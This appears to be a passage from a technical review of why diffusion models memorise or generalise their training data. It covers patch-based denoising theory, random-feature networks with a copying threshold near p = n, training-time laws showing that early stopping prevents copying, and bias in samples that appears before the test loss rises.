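For n = 10,000, log n is 9.21, and an observer who is wrong 1% of the time needs a patch with at least 9.06 nats of information. Fano's inequality does not show that the weights settle as soon as the patch's information I exceeds log n, so Hunt and colleagues also need the random energy model.

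If the pixels are independent with variance 1 and the noise has variance T relative to the signal, a patch of L × L pixels has I = (L²/2) log(1 + 1/T). The largest patch that avoids memorisation has a side of

L_c = √(2 log n / log(1 + 1/T)).

| Noise variance T | L_c with 10,000 images | L_c with 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 61 |
| 10 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

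Squaring the number of images widens the patch by only about 40%. Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar, so a patch holds less information and can be larger. Hunt and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this information using a Gaussian with the same covariance as the patches. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, with 256 to 16,384 training images, the weights for 5 × 5 patches settled close to where this bound predicts.

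A patch can also be too small. In a test at a noise variance of 1, the model denoised a face from the training set and a new one. With 5 × 5 patches, the results were similarly poor for both faces. The model denoised the new face best with 7 × 7 patches. With 15 × 15 patches, it restored the training face perfectly but failed on the new one. The best patch size is therefore about the largest that avoids memorisation.

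### Why large photographs may need few additional examples

How much of an image a denoiser needs depends on how its variation is spread over coarse and fine patterns. The power spectrum P(k) is the strength of the waves that repeat k times per unit of length. In photographs it is close to

P(k) = A/k^(2−ε), with ε typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

(The introduction to Hunt and colleagues' paper gives the exponent as −2−ε, but the derivation uses −2+ε.) Noise has the same strength T at every k, so it hides all waves with P(k) below T. The finest pattern still visible is about (T/A)^(1/(2−ε)) in size, and a good denoiser needs patches at least this large.

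At high noise, the largest patch that avoids memorisation has a side proportional to √(T log n). Setting it equal to the required size gives

T log n ∝ T^(2/(2−ε)), and therefore log n ∝ T^(ε/(2−ε)).

For a required patch of side L, T is proportional to L^(2−ε), so log n is proportional to L^ε. The largest possible patch is the whole image, so for images of L × L pixels the number of examples grows as exp(c L^ε), where the constant c depends on the data.

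If ε were zero, the images would look statistically the same at every magnification, and larger images would need no additional examples. For ε above zero the growth is slow compared with an exponential in the number of pixels, but it is sensitive to ε. Suppose that 10,000 images are enough at 32 × 32 pixels:

| ε | Images needed at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 450,000 |
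| 0.2 | 100 million |
| 0.3 | 2 × 10^11 |

An exponential in the number of pixels would instead give 10^4,096. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of growth due to ε in their data, but their images were small. The law implies that each doubling of an image's side length adds more training images than the previous doubling, whereas Kadkhodaie and colleagues found the opposite between 40 and 160 pixels. They suggest that once the coarse content of an image is fixed, its fine details take less data to learn. They measured the gap between training and test error in trained networks, so the two results need not agree.

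### How closely the theories match real networks

Only the patch theory predicts individual images. Hunt and colleagues compared its predictions with the output of U-Nets and transformers trained on 10,000 images from each collection. They chose the patch sizes by denoising about 2,000 held-out images, without looking at the networks' output. The table gives the median r², the share of variation in pixel values that the patch model explains, at 30 passes (near the best match) and at 400.

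| Collection | Transformer, 30 passes | Transformer, 400 passes | U-Net, 30 passes | U-Net, 400 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Early in training, networks trained on separate subsets also agreed with each other and with patch models built from either subset. For CIFAR-10, Hunt and colleagues used a variant of the patch model that also compares patches at different positions, because it matched the networks better at this stage.

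Images can look different even when r² is high, because coarse patches of light and dark account for most of the variation in pixel values. Hunt and colleagues note that the images changed more to the eye than one would expect from the numbers. Early samples looked like mosaics of patches, while later ones were coherent across the whole image.

| | Low-dimensional surface | Hierarchy | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
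| Assumption about the data | d* hidden numbers determine each data point | A grammar generates the data | For the growth law, a power spectrum close to 1/k² |
| Assumption about the model | It uses the exact empirical score | It groups parts that occur in similar surroundings | Each pixel's estimate is an exact average based on its patch |
| Number of examples | Exponential in d* | A power of the size of the surroundings | Exponential in the information in a patch |
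| Prediction for real networks | When copying sets in, if the network fits the training set exactly | How the range of coherence grows | Individual images, early in training |

Kadkhodaie and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to distinguish between these explanations, although they designed it to test their own. They rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces in the same way and trained a network on the result. This preserves all distances between images, so the intrinsic dimension and the collapse time of the empirical score do not change. But the network denoised the rearranged faces much worse than ordinary ones. Low dimension alone therefore does not determine what this network can learn from 100,000 images. The patch theory predicts this result, because adjacent pixels no longer come from the same part of the face.

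Low dimension was not enough in a simpler case either. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 images of a disk that varied in only five ways: the disk's horizontal position, vertical position, size and brightness, and the brightness of the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes everything else. The network kept those five but also kept waves along the edge of the disk and in the background, and its error was larger than the best denoiser's.

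The patch theory fails later in training. After 300 passes, transformers trained on separate sets of 10,000 images still produced similar images from the same noise, but these images were now coherent over longer distances than patches can explain. Something other than small patches must have kept these networks from copying their training images. Hunt and colleagues note that their theory leaves out a preference for linear functions and other effects of the architecture and training.

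## Trained networks with limited capacity (2025 to 2026)

A network may fail to copy its training examples because it is too small to represent the empirical score. George, Veiga and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, calculated this limit for a two-layer network at the end of training. The network changes from generalising to copying when it has about as many hidden units as training examples.

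### A network with random features

At a fixed diffusion time t, the network estimates the score as

ŝ(x) = (1/√p) A φ(Wx/√d).

Here W is a fixed p × d matrix of independent Gaussian entries, and training adjusts only the d × p matrix A. The number of hidden units, also called features, is p. The function φ acts on each hidden unit separately. George and colleagues mostly use the ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, shifted so that its average output is zero. Each of the d output coordinates has p trainable weights, so the network has pd in total. Each t has its own network.

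In the simplest case, the data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the true score is −x. Once the network has enough features to represent this linear function, further flexibility only helps it fit individual training examples.

The loss is quadratic in A, so its minimiser has an explicit formula, as in linear regression. The formula contains nonlinear functions of random matrices, which are hard to average. The Gaussian equivalence principle replaces them with something simpler. If the columns of X are the noised training points, the replacement is

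φ(WX/√d) → μ₁ WX/√d + v Ω,

where Ω is a matrix of Gaussian noise independent of W and X. The constant μ₁ is the average of g φ(g) for a standard Gaussian number g, and μ₁² + v² is the average of φ(g)². Each feature thus becomes a linear function of the input plus noise, with the same total variance as before. For the shifted ReLU, the linear part has about 73% of that variance. If one example appears with several noise draws, the corresponding entries of Ω are correlated.

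As d, n and p go to infinity with n/d and p/d fixed, this replacement does not change the training and test errors. Only Gaussian matrices remain, and a standard method from random matrix theory then gives the errors as the solution of four algebraic equations.

### The change near p = n

With unlimited noise draws for each training example, the training loss equals the loss of the empirical score plus Δ times the mean squared distance between the learned and empirical scores. At small t the empirical score has almost no loss, so a low training loss means the learned score is close to the empirical one.

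The true score has a much higher training loss. At t = 0.01 its loss is e^(−2t) = 0.98 per coordinate, only slightly below the loss of 1 from always guessing zero noise. The noise is so weak compared with the variation in the data that knowing the data distribution barely helps to estimate the noise.

The equations become short when n and p are both much larger than d. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, derive this limit for a version of the network that also receives a condition, such as a caption. The equations of George and colleagues simplify in the same way. Let ρ be the share of the training examples that the features cannot fit. It is the positive solution of

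c ρ² + [b + c(p/n − 1)] ρ − b = 0,

where b and c depend only on φ and t. The training loss is e^(−2t)ρ/(Δ + e^(−2t)ρ), and the learned score has an average slope of −1/(Δ + e^(−2t)ρ). As t goes to zero, so does b, and ρ approaches 1 − p/n until it reaches zero at p = n. For the shifted ReLU at t = 0.01, b ≈ 0.0045 and c ≈ 0.086, which gives these values (calculated here from the equations, with no penalty on large weights):

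| p/n | Unfitted share ρ | Training loss | Average slope of the score | Squared score error per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | −1.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | −1.1 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.96 | −1.8 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.91 | −4.5 | 49 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −15 | 390 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.22 | −39 | 1,600 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | −50 | 2,450 |

The true score has a slope of −1, and near a training point the empirical score has a slope of −1/Δ ≈ −50. As p grows, the network moves gradually from the true score to the empirical one. At p = n/2 the squared error is already three times the mean square of the true score. The training loss has fallen only from 0.98 to 0.96 by then, so it gives little sign of this error.

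Counting weights makes the threshold plausible. At low noise, all the noised versions of one example have nearly the same features, so the training set amounts to about n different feature vectors. Each output coordinate has p weights, so it can fit its target values at about p of these vectors. At p = n, the number of trainable weights, pd, equals the number of values in the training set, nd.

At large t the empirical and the true score nearly coincide, and a larger network is simply more accurate.

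### The number of noise copies

The results change if training uses only a few noise draws per example. With one draw (k = 1), training fixes the network's output at a single point near each example, and the network can match that value without learning to pull nearby points towards the example. With many draws, the points surround the example and the correct outputs all point back to it, so a network that fits them has learned this pull.

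George and colleagues solve the cases k = 1 and k = ∞ exactly. At small t, the test error for k = 1 is at least a hundred times smaller than for k = ∞. The error for k = 1 peaks at p = n and falls again for larger p, a pattern known as double descent. More noise draws thus increase copying when p is larger than n, but when p is smaller than n they improve the score by averaging out errors due to the noise. In simulations with d = 100, the curves for k = 100 were already close to those for k = ∞.

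Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, extended the solution to any finite k and found that the test loss always starts to rise near p = n. In practice, k is large. They estimate that a standard model trained on CIFAR-10 uses about 2,000 noise draws per image.

George and colleagues checked for actual copying by running the reverse process 5,000 times with the learned score. With k = 50, many runs ended on a training example when n was smaller than p, and none did when n was larger. However, each run started at t = 0.1 from a noised training example, so the test shows that samples already near a training example can end on it, but not that samples starting from pure noise would reach one.

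They also trained U-Nets of two sizes on subsets of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, for 4,000 passes through the data. Copying became more frequent as the training set shrank relative to the network. In networks that were large for their training set, copying also increased with k. These trends agree with the theory, but two network sizes are too few to locate a threshold.

In Kim and Lee's version, a more informative condition makes copying begin in smaller networks, because less of each image remains to be fitted. They tested this with U-Nets trained on 32,768 images to reconstruct 32 × 32 photographs of celebrities from coarse versions. Copying began at smaller widths when the coarse versions had 8 × 8 pixels than when they had 4 × 4. With 2 × 2 pixels, even the widest network copied in only 4.5% of cases when given a condition from the training set. Some of this copying is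 hard to avoid, because a detailed condition leaves few plausible results other than the original.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

For the exact empirical score, the number of examples needed to avoid copying grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. In *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models*, George and Macris (2026) find that this number grows much more slowly for the random-feature network. They use the same hidden-manifold data as Achilli and colleagues, and let the intrinsic dimension d* grow in proportion to d.

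On a curved surface, the true score has no simple formula. George and Macris compute the true score's loss from a free energy known from work on spin glasses, and subtract it from the network's test loss to get the error of the learned score. They then find the smallest n at which this error, multiplied by Δ², falls below a chosen level. For flat surfaces, this n grows roughly in proportion to d*, not d. They fix the width at p = 1,000d, and a different width would probably change the number of examples needed, since copying depends on p/n.

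A flat surface helps because copying causes errors only in the directions along it. In the perpendicular directions, both the empirical and the true score pull a noised point straight back to the surface, so a network that approaches the empirical score is accurate there. When p is somewhat larger than n, the total error can even fall as the network grows, because the error in the perpendicular directions falls by more than the error along the surface rises.

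The advantage shrinks quickly when the surface is curved. George and Macris replaced each coordinate u of a flat surface with 0.975u + 0.223(u² − 1)/√2, so that the curved part has 5% of the variance. The curves for different values of d* moved closer together, and the drop in error beyond p = n began to disappear.

In their calculation, the curved part acts like independent noise in all d coordinates. At t = 0.001 the diffusion noise has a variance of only 0.002, so even this 5% looks like real variation in every direction. But Achilli and colleagues found that, for the exact empirical score, the collapse still depends mainly on d* when the surface is curved. The difference probably comes from the fixed first layer, which cannot adapt to the shape of the surface. The theory therefore does not show that curved data would be equally hard for a network whose layers are all trained.

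### Comparing the losses of two candidate models

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) predicts, without solving the training problem, when copying starts. The data come from K Gaussian clusters with the same variance σ² in every direction. The denoiser has the form that is exact for a mixture of M such clusters, and training adjusts the M centres and a shared variance. It can represent the true distribution when M = K, and can store all n training samples when M = n and the variance is zero.

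For values of M in between, they compare the true denoiser with one that has stored M of the n training examples and ignores the rest. They hypothesise that a trained model copies if the second denoiser has the lower training loss.

Let ψ be the signal-to-noise ratio, e^(−2t)/Δ. When d is large and the clusters are far apart, the squared errors in the estimated clean data exceed those of the empirical score by about

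- dσ²/(1 + ψσ²) for the true denoiser,
- C(1 − M/n)dσ² for the partial copy, with C between 1 and 2.

The second formula has a simple explanation. The partial copy reconstructs its stored examples almost perfectly and confuses each of the others with a stored one. Two independent points from the same cluster are a squared distance of about 2dσ² apart, which corresponds to C = 2. At a single noise level, the two losses are equal when

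M/n = 1 − 1/[C(1 + ψσ²)].

Training covers many noise levels, so the actual prediction contains a weighted average over them. For any fixed weighting, copying should start at a value of M proportional to n.

To test this, Buchanan and colleagues trained models for many combinations of n, d and K, and recorded the M at which at least half of 50 generated samples were copies. They fitted the weighting to some of these combinations and used it to predict M for the others. The squared error in M/n was below 0.0002, and the predicted threshold was always M = (4/5)n. With C = 2, this corresponds to a noise level at which ψσ² = 1.5.

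The figure of 4/5 comes from the fitted weighting, not from the theory. The experiment confirms that a single ratio holds across all the combinations. Buchanan and colleagues also found a similar transition with image-like data, made by giving clothing pictures random colours, but there they compared only the general pattern.

At the threshold, the M centres contain 0.8nd numbers, and the random-feature network has nd trainable weights at its own threshold. Two quite different models thus begin to copy the training set when they have about as many adjustable numbers as it contains.

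### Separating the two scores by loss and by network size

*Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does not restrict the network to a special form. Its first result, on estimation, is that the training loss of the true score exceeds that of the empirical score by exactly the mean squared difference between the two, averaged over noised training points. For well-separated clusters at low noise, this gap is at least of order d/Δ unless n is exponentially large in d. In the Gaussian example at t = 0.01, the gap is 49.5 per coordinate, which multiplied by Δ gives the loss of 0.98 found above.

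In their second result, Ye and colleagues construct ReLU networks that approximate each score with an error of about ε. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the network for the empirical score has n parameters, and the one for the true score has ε^(−d/(2β)), where β is the smoothness of the density. Only the first count grows with n, so the network for the true score is smaller when the training set is large enough.

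This result is weaker than the word "separation" suggests. Both figures are upper bounds, so they do not rule out a smaller network for the empirical score. The true score's network is compact only for very smooth or low-dimensional data. With d = 32, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, it has about 10^8 parameters, more than the empirical score needs for any training set of fewer than 10^8 examples.

At low noise, the slope of the empirical score between two training points grows as 1/Δ², while the slope of the true score stays bounded for Gaussian data. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits how steep a network's output can be, so it should discourage copying. In simulations with eight Gaussian clusters, it reduced copying and improved the learned distribution when the training set had 3,200 examples. With 10,000 examples there was little copying to prevent, and strong weight decay made the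 model worse.

Ye and colleagues also reduced the capacity of a trained network. They trained a transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removed the 20% of its attention heads that contributed least at low noise, and trained it further. The share of copies among its samples fell from 73.8% to 68.6%. Removing heads at random lowered the share slightly more, to 66.9%, but gave worse image quality. The experiment supports a modest effect of capacity on copying.

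### Large networks that do not copy

Capacity explains why copying depends on network size as well as on the data. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* reports that larger models still copy training images at training set sizes where smaller models no longer do, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches.

The parameter count also fits two earlier experiments. Dividing the number of parameters by the number of values per image gives a threshold of about 1,200 images for Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net, which still produced near-copies when trained on 1,000 images but not when trained on 100,000. For the U-Net that Biroli and colleagues trained on LSUN, the threshold is about 2,100 images, between their training set sizes of 200 and 40,000. These sizes are too far apart to test the estimate closely, since a threshold ten times higher would fit equally well.

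However, a network large enough to copy its training examples need not do so. The theories of George and colleagues and of Kim and Lee describe the minimum of the loss, which a real training run may never reach. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a network of width 4,096 had copied more than 95% of its training examples after 4,000 passes through the data, while one of width 256 had copied barely 10% after 100,000. Even the wide network produced valid new samples before it began to copy.

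Urfin and colleagues obtained their best results from large networks with suitable regularisation, such as stopping training early, so limiting the size of the network is not the best way to prevent copying either.

On large datasets, standard training produces good models with no visible copying. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) proposes the explanation that copying would eventually begin, but only after an impractical amount of training, because the training time needed grows in proportion to the number of examples.

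## How stopping training early prevents copying (2025 to 2026)

In 2025 two groups independently measured how long a network must train before it copies its training examples. Bonnaire and colleagues found that a network begins to generate good images after a number of training steps that does not depend on the number of training examples n, and begins to copy after a number proportional to n. If n is large, the interval between the two is long, and a model whose training stops within it produces good, new images.

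### Two training times in networks trained on faces

Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on n CelebA photographs, with n between 128 and 32,768, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The networks had 16, 32 or 64 channels in the first layer (the width W), or about 1, 4 or 16 million parameters. They were trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which at each step adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on a random batch of images, here at most 512. At 40 points during training, the researchers generated 10,000 images, measured their quality by the FID and counted copies with the usual nearest-neighbour rule (a distance ratio below one third).

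At width 32, the FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 steps for every number of training images n, and then stayed flat. Copying began after about 300n steps, so with fewer than about 330 images the network starts to copy before its images are good. With 1,000 images the useful interval runs from 100,000 to 300,000 steps, and with 32,768 images it extends to almost 10 million. One network trained on 1,024 images had an FID of 35.1 after 190,000 steps and produced no copies. After 1.62 million steps, 47.2% of its samples were copies.

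The training and test losses at t = 0.01 were nearly equal at first and separated at a time that was also proportional to n. The first copies appeared somewhat later, because a network must overfit for a while before it reproduces training images. With 32,768 images, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps.

Wider networks reached both stages sooner. Good images took about 3,000,000/W steps, and the time at which copying began was proportional to n/W. These rules give the following numbers of steps:

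| Width W | Parameters | Good images | Copying, n = 1,000 | Copying, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 190,000 | 600,000 | 6 million |
| 32 | 4 million | 94,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 64 | 16 million | 47,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

The smallest training set for which the useful interval exists is thus about the same for all three widths. Longer training requires more images to avoid copying. For example, a network trained for eight times as many steps as it needs to produce good images would require about 2,500 training images. Bonnaire and colleagues expect the required number to level off at the capacity limit, beyond which a network cannot copy its training set however long it trains.

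Copying begins at a time proportional to n even when the network sees every image at every step. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this because, with batches of 512, 300n steps always amount to about 154,000 passes through the data, so a fixed number of repetitions of each image could have explained when copying began. They trained networks on 128 to 512 images and used the whole training set at every step, which made the number of repetitions equal to the number of steps. With 512 images, copying began after about four times as many repetitions of each image as with 128. The number of repetitions therefore cannot be what triggers copying, although this control covers only a fourfold range of small training sets.

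### Two groups of eigenvalues

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues followed the training of the random-feature network that George and colleagues had solved at the end of training. The loss is quadratic in the trainable matrix A, so gradient descent with small steps obeys a linear equation,

dA/dτ = −2Δ (d/p) A U + a constant matrix,

where τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate (the step size) and divided by d². The p × p matrix U contains the average products of all pairs of features over the noised training set. If A starts at zero, its component along an eigenvector of U with eigenvalue λ has completed a fraction

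1 − exp(−2Δ(d/p)λτ)

of its change by time τ. This takes a time of about p/(2dΔλ), so the network learns the directions with large eigenvalues first.

The Gaussian equivalence principle splits each feature into a linear function of the input and a noise term with variance v². Part of this noise, with variance c, is the same for all noised versions of one training example, and the rest, with variance b, differs between them. These are the same b and c as in the earlier equation for the share of examples that the features cannot fit. When n and p are both much larger than d, and p is larger than n, the two parts of the features produce separate groups of eigenvalues.

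The linear part responds only to the d directions of the input. For data with variance 1, it gives d eigenvalues of about μ₁²p/d, which lie between

v² + μ₁²(√(p/d) − 1)² and v² + μ₁²(√(p/d) + 1)².

The shared noise gives every training example a feature vector of its own. These n vectors have a squared length of about cp, are nearly perpendicular to each other and enter U with a weight of 1/n each. They therefore give n eigenvalues of about cp/n, between

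b + c(√(p/n) − 1)² and b + c(√(p/n) + 1)².

The remaining eigenvalues are equal to b, and their eigenvectors have no effect on the loss.

The first group does not depend on n, because any large sample reveals the same d directions. The second shrinks as n grows, because each example contributes a smaller share of the average. For p much larger than n, the training times are about

1/(2Δμ₁²) for the first group and n/(2Δcd) for the second.

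For the shifted ReLU at t = 0.01, μ₁² = 0.25 and c ≈ 0.086, so the second time is about 2.9n/d times the first. With d = 100 and a million features, the formulas give:

| Examples n | First group (100 eigenvalues) | Second group (n eigenvalues) | Ratio of the times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,450 to 2,550 | 81 to 92 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 2,450 to 2,550 | 7.0 to 10.4 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 2,450 to 2,550 | 0.4 to 1.5 | 2,900 |

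Bonnaire and colleagues prove that the training and test losses coincide between the two times in the limit of large n/d and p/d. After the second time, the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises. In simulations with d = 100 and p = 6,400, the losses separated at the time the theory predicted. The theory does not reproduce the effect of width in the U-Nets, since the factor 1/√p in front of the random-feature network makes both times independent of p.

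### How repeated noising creates the slow group

*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) covers networks whose first layer also learns. It describes training with the neural tangent kernel K(x, y), which measures how much a training step on the input y changes the network's output at x. If each of the n examples appears with k noise draws, the values of K for all pairs of the nk noised points form the Gram matrix, which determines how the outputs change at every moment of training. In the lazy regime K stays constant, and the network learns a component with eigenvalue λ in a time of about nk/(dλ).

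They consider kernels that depend only on the inner product x·y/d. For two different examples this product is close to zero when d is large, so K is nearly a linear function of it. Two noised versions of the same example are much more alike, and K is then larger than the linear function by a fixed amount. Such pairs exist only if k is at least 2. When n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues that matter for the score form two groups:

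- g₁(nk/d)ν for the features of the data distribution,
- g₂ + g₃(k − 1)Δ/ν for the features of individual examples.

Here ν = e^(−2t)λ_C + Δ is the variance of the noised data along an eigenvector of the data covariance with eigenvalue λ_C, and g₁, g₂ and g₃ depend on the kernel and t. The first group is of order nk/d and takes a training time of order 1. The second is of order k and takes a time of order n/d.

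The eigenvectors indicate what the network learns in each stage. Each eigenvector in the first group gives the coordinates of the noised training points along one principal direction of the data. Those in the second group contain the difference between each noise draw and the average of the k draws for the same example. To fit the second group, the network has to change its output from one side of a training example to the other, which is how the empirical score pulls samples towards that example.

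This result is compatible with the full-batch control. Copying requires some repetition, because the slow group does not exist without a second noise draw. But once the group exists, learning it takes time of order n/d for any fixed k, so the number of repetitions does not determine when copying starts.

The order of learning is the same for larger training sets. If n lies between two successive powers of d, say d² and d³, the network first learns the linear part of the score, then the quadratic part, and only later the features of individual examples. In this limit it can still only approximate the empirical score, so it copies the training examples only partially.

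Urfin and colleagues also calculate the squared distance between the true score and the learned score averaged over many training sets. If training continues to the end, this squared distance grows as 1/t² at small t and does not shrink with more data. With the best amount of regularisation, which acts much like stopping early, it falls as (d/n)².

### Removing the slow group

Urfin and colleagues tested whether the small eigenvalues cause copying by generating images with only the r largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, which roughly corresponds to stopping training at a certain time. They used the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network, 256 to 3,072 greyscale CelebA faces and eight noise draws per face.

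As r increased, the FID fell at about the same r for every n. Copying began at an r proportional to n, and for the larger training sets the test loss was lowest near r = n. With 3,072 training faces, the images were blurred at small r. At intermediate r they were sharper and differed from the training faces in gender, hairstyle and accessories. With all 24,576 eigenvalues, every image shown was a copy. With few training faces, however, copying began before the FID reached its minimum, so no r gave both the best quality and no copies.

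Each run started from noise that had been paired with a particular face in training, which makes copying more likely. The proportions of copies are therefore not comparable with those from fresh noise. The kernel's first group had about n eigenvalues, whereas the theory predicts d. Urfin and colleagues attribute this difference to the uneven variation of natural images.

In a second test, they trained a U-Net of ordinary width, whose kernel changes during training, on 256 faces. The gap after the kernel's n-th eigenvalue persisted while the share of copies rose from 0 to 0.86. They then added a penalty on large weights. In the lazy regime, a penalty of strength γ multiplies the component with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + γ), so it keeps 99% of a component with λ = 100γ but only 1% of one with λ = γ/100. They set γ to the n-th eigenvalue and updated γ as the network changed.

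With this penalty, the model produced no copies in 10,000 training steps, compared with about half of the samples without it, and the test loss was no worse. This is stronger evidence than the matching time scales because the experiment changed the suspected cause while keeping the training set and number of steps the same. However, it used only one small training set, and 10,000 steps cannot show whether the penalty prevents copying or only delays it.

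### Larger networks, other data and other optimisers

Bonnaire and colleagues used small networks, small images and SGD in their experiments, whereas most diffusion models train with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. They tried Adam only on data from two Gaussian clusters in eight dimensions. Copying still began at a time proportional to n, but both times came after far fewer steps than with SGD.

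Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found the same law in much larger networks trained with Adam, reported in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. The training and validation losses separated at a time roughly proportional to n, and the share of generated images that were copies rose after that. By the end of training, this share was 1% for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones. When training on 16,384 images was stopped as the losses separated, the model had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies.

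The same proportionality held for Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on up to 8,192 captioned images of 256 × 256 pixels, and for a text model with 165 million parameters, which generates by filling in masked characters and was trained on 64 to 1,024 passages. The law therefore does not depend on SGD, small networks or Gaussian noise. But these training sets are tiny compared with those of commercial models, and the number of steps per example differs between optimisers and networks. In practice one would have to measure that number on a small subset and multiply it by n.

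Favero and colleagues explain the law with a local argument. At low noise, the difference between the empirical and the true score is largest near the training points, where it consists of a field that points inwards. They take a test function of this shape around one training point and calculate its average eigenvalue under a kernel. Since only 1/n of the noised training data lies near that point, the eigenvalue is proportional to σ^ν/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ν describes how smooth the kernel is. The time needed to learn the field is therefore at least of order

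n/σ^ν,

with ν = 1 for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network and ν = 2 for random features. Simulations of networks with one hidden layer agreed with the dependence on both n and σ, including networks outside the lazy regime. The time was almost the same for small batches and for the full training set, which supports the control of Bonnaire and colleagues.

The argument also suggests why models are more likely to copy duplicated images. If an image appears 100 times in the training set, a fraction 100/n of the noised data lies near it, so a network should learn the field around it about 100 times sooner. This fits the evidence from Stable Diffusion, where the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted were heavily duplicated in the training data.

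Stopping early cannot make up for too little training data. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from a hierarchical grammar, where new strings can be checked against the rules. In one grammar, learning all the rules took about 4,096 examples. With 16,384 training strings, the network generated mostly valid new strings well before it began to copy, but with 256, its output became valid only as it began to copy. In a deeper grammar that needed about 10,000 examples, a network trained on 1,024 strings learned the lower levels of the rules but never the upper ones.

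### Large learning rates

The learning rate affects copying in two opposite ways. Raising it makes training reach every stage sooner, because the number of steps needed in the linear equation above is inversely proportional to the learning rate. But if it is too high, training cannot settle at the empirical score.

Near a minimum of the loss with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is larger than 2/η, the distance grows, and at h = 3/η it doubles at every step. Training can therefore settle only at minima that are flat enough for its learning rate. The empirical score changes very steeply around the training points at low noise, and a network that reproduces it has a sharply curved loss.

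Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, proved this for one-dimensional data and a two-layer ReLU network. If the noise variance σ² is small enough and the learning rate is at least of order σ², SGD cannot settle stably at a minimum whose loss is arbitrarily close to that of the empirical score. The same holds for full-batch gradient descent, so the cause is the step size, not random sampling. Small experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond one dimension.

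Unlike early stopping, this limit applies no matter how long training continues. But it rules out only an arbitrarily close fit, and a network can copy with a less exact score. For example, the U-Net in which Bonnaire and colleagues found 47.2% copies was trained at a constant learning rate of 0.01. The limit also disappears if the learning rate falls towards zero during training, as in many training schedules.

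### Bias before the test loss rises

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) show in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* that stopping training when the test loss is lowest, a natural rule, can be too late. By then, a model's samples can already be closer to its training data than fresh samples from the true distribution would be, an effect the researchers call bias.

They trained 15 U-Nets with Adam, each on a different set of 1,024 grey CelebA faces, and compared the images that pairs of networks generated from the same noise. On average, the images were most alike after about 620 passes through the data, while the test loss reached its minimum after about 1,333. Between those points, the networks became better at denoising new faces, but the faces they generated became less alike. Favero and colleagues had compared two CelebA models in the same way and concluded that the images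 start to diverge when copying begins. In the averages over 105 pairs of networks, the divergence started earlier.

Growing disagreement shows that the networks depend on their training sets, but it does not show that their samples move towards the training images. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore also gave pairs of networks the same noised images. At first, the networks disagreed equally about new faces and faces from one network's training set. After the point of greatest similarity, the two levels of disagreement separated, and the gap was clear by the time the test loss reached its minimum. The usual copying rule did not detect this, since it classed fewer than one sample in 1,000 as a copy throughout training.

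The batches contained 512 images, so 1,333 passes took only about 2,700 steps. With SGD, copying on a training set of this size began after about 300,000 steps, so a stopping time found with one optimiser does not apply to another.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested this more directly with sequences of 16 symbols from a grammar with four levels, for which they could compute the exact denoiser and draw as many fresh sequences as they needed. They trained transformers on 12,000 sequences and compared the distance from each generated sequence to its nearest training sequence with the same distance for fresh sequences. The two distributions were most similar well before the test loss reached its minimum. At the minimum, the models were more likely to restore the original from a corrupted training sequence than from a corrupted new one. The interval between these two times was longer with 5,000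 training sequences, and the bias towards training sequences was negligible with 70,000.

They explain this by the order in which a network learns the levels of the grammar. It learns the short-range rules first, with enough examples that any two networks learn the same ones. At some level the examples no longer suffice, and the network fits an approximation that depends on its particular training sequences. Even a biased approximation is better than none, so the test loss continues to fall. The training loss contains a term that rewards the bias, but this term averages to zero on fresh data, so the test loss does not reveal the bias.

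The effect also appears without a neural network. Garnier-Brun and colleagues randomly changed symbols in the training sequences, using one parameter to set how often. The amount of change that gave the lowest test loss left the samples too close to the training set. They cite a similar result by Biroli and Mézard for blurred training points in high dimensions. The amount of blur that gives the best estimate of the true distribution is so small that the estimate depends strongly on the particular training set.

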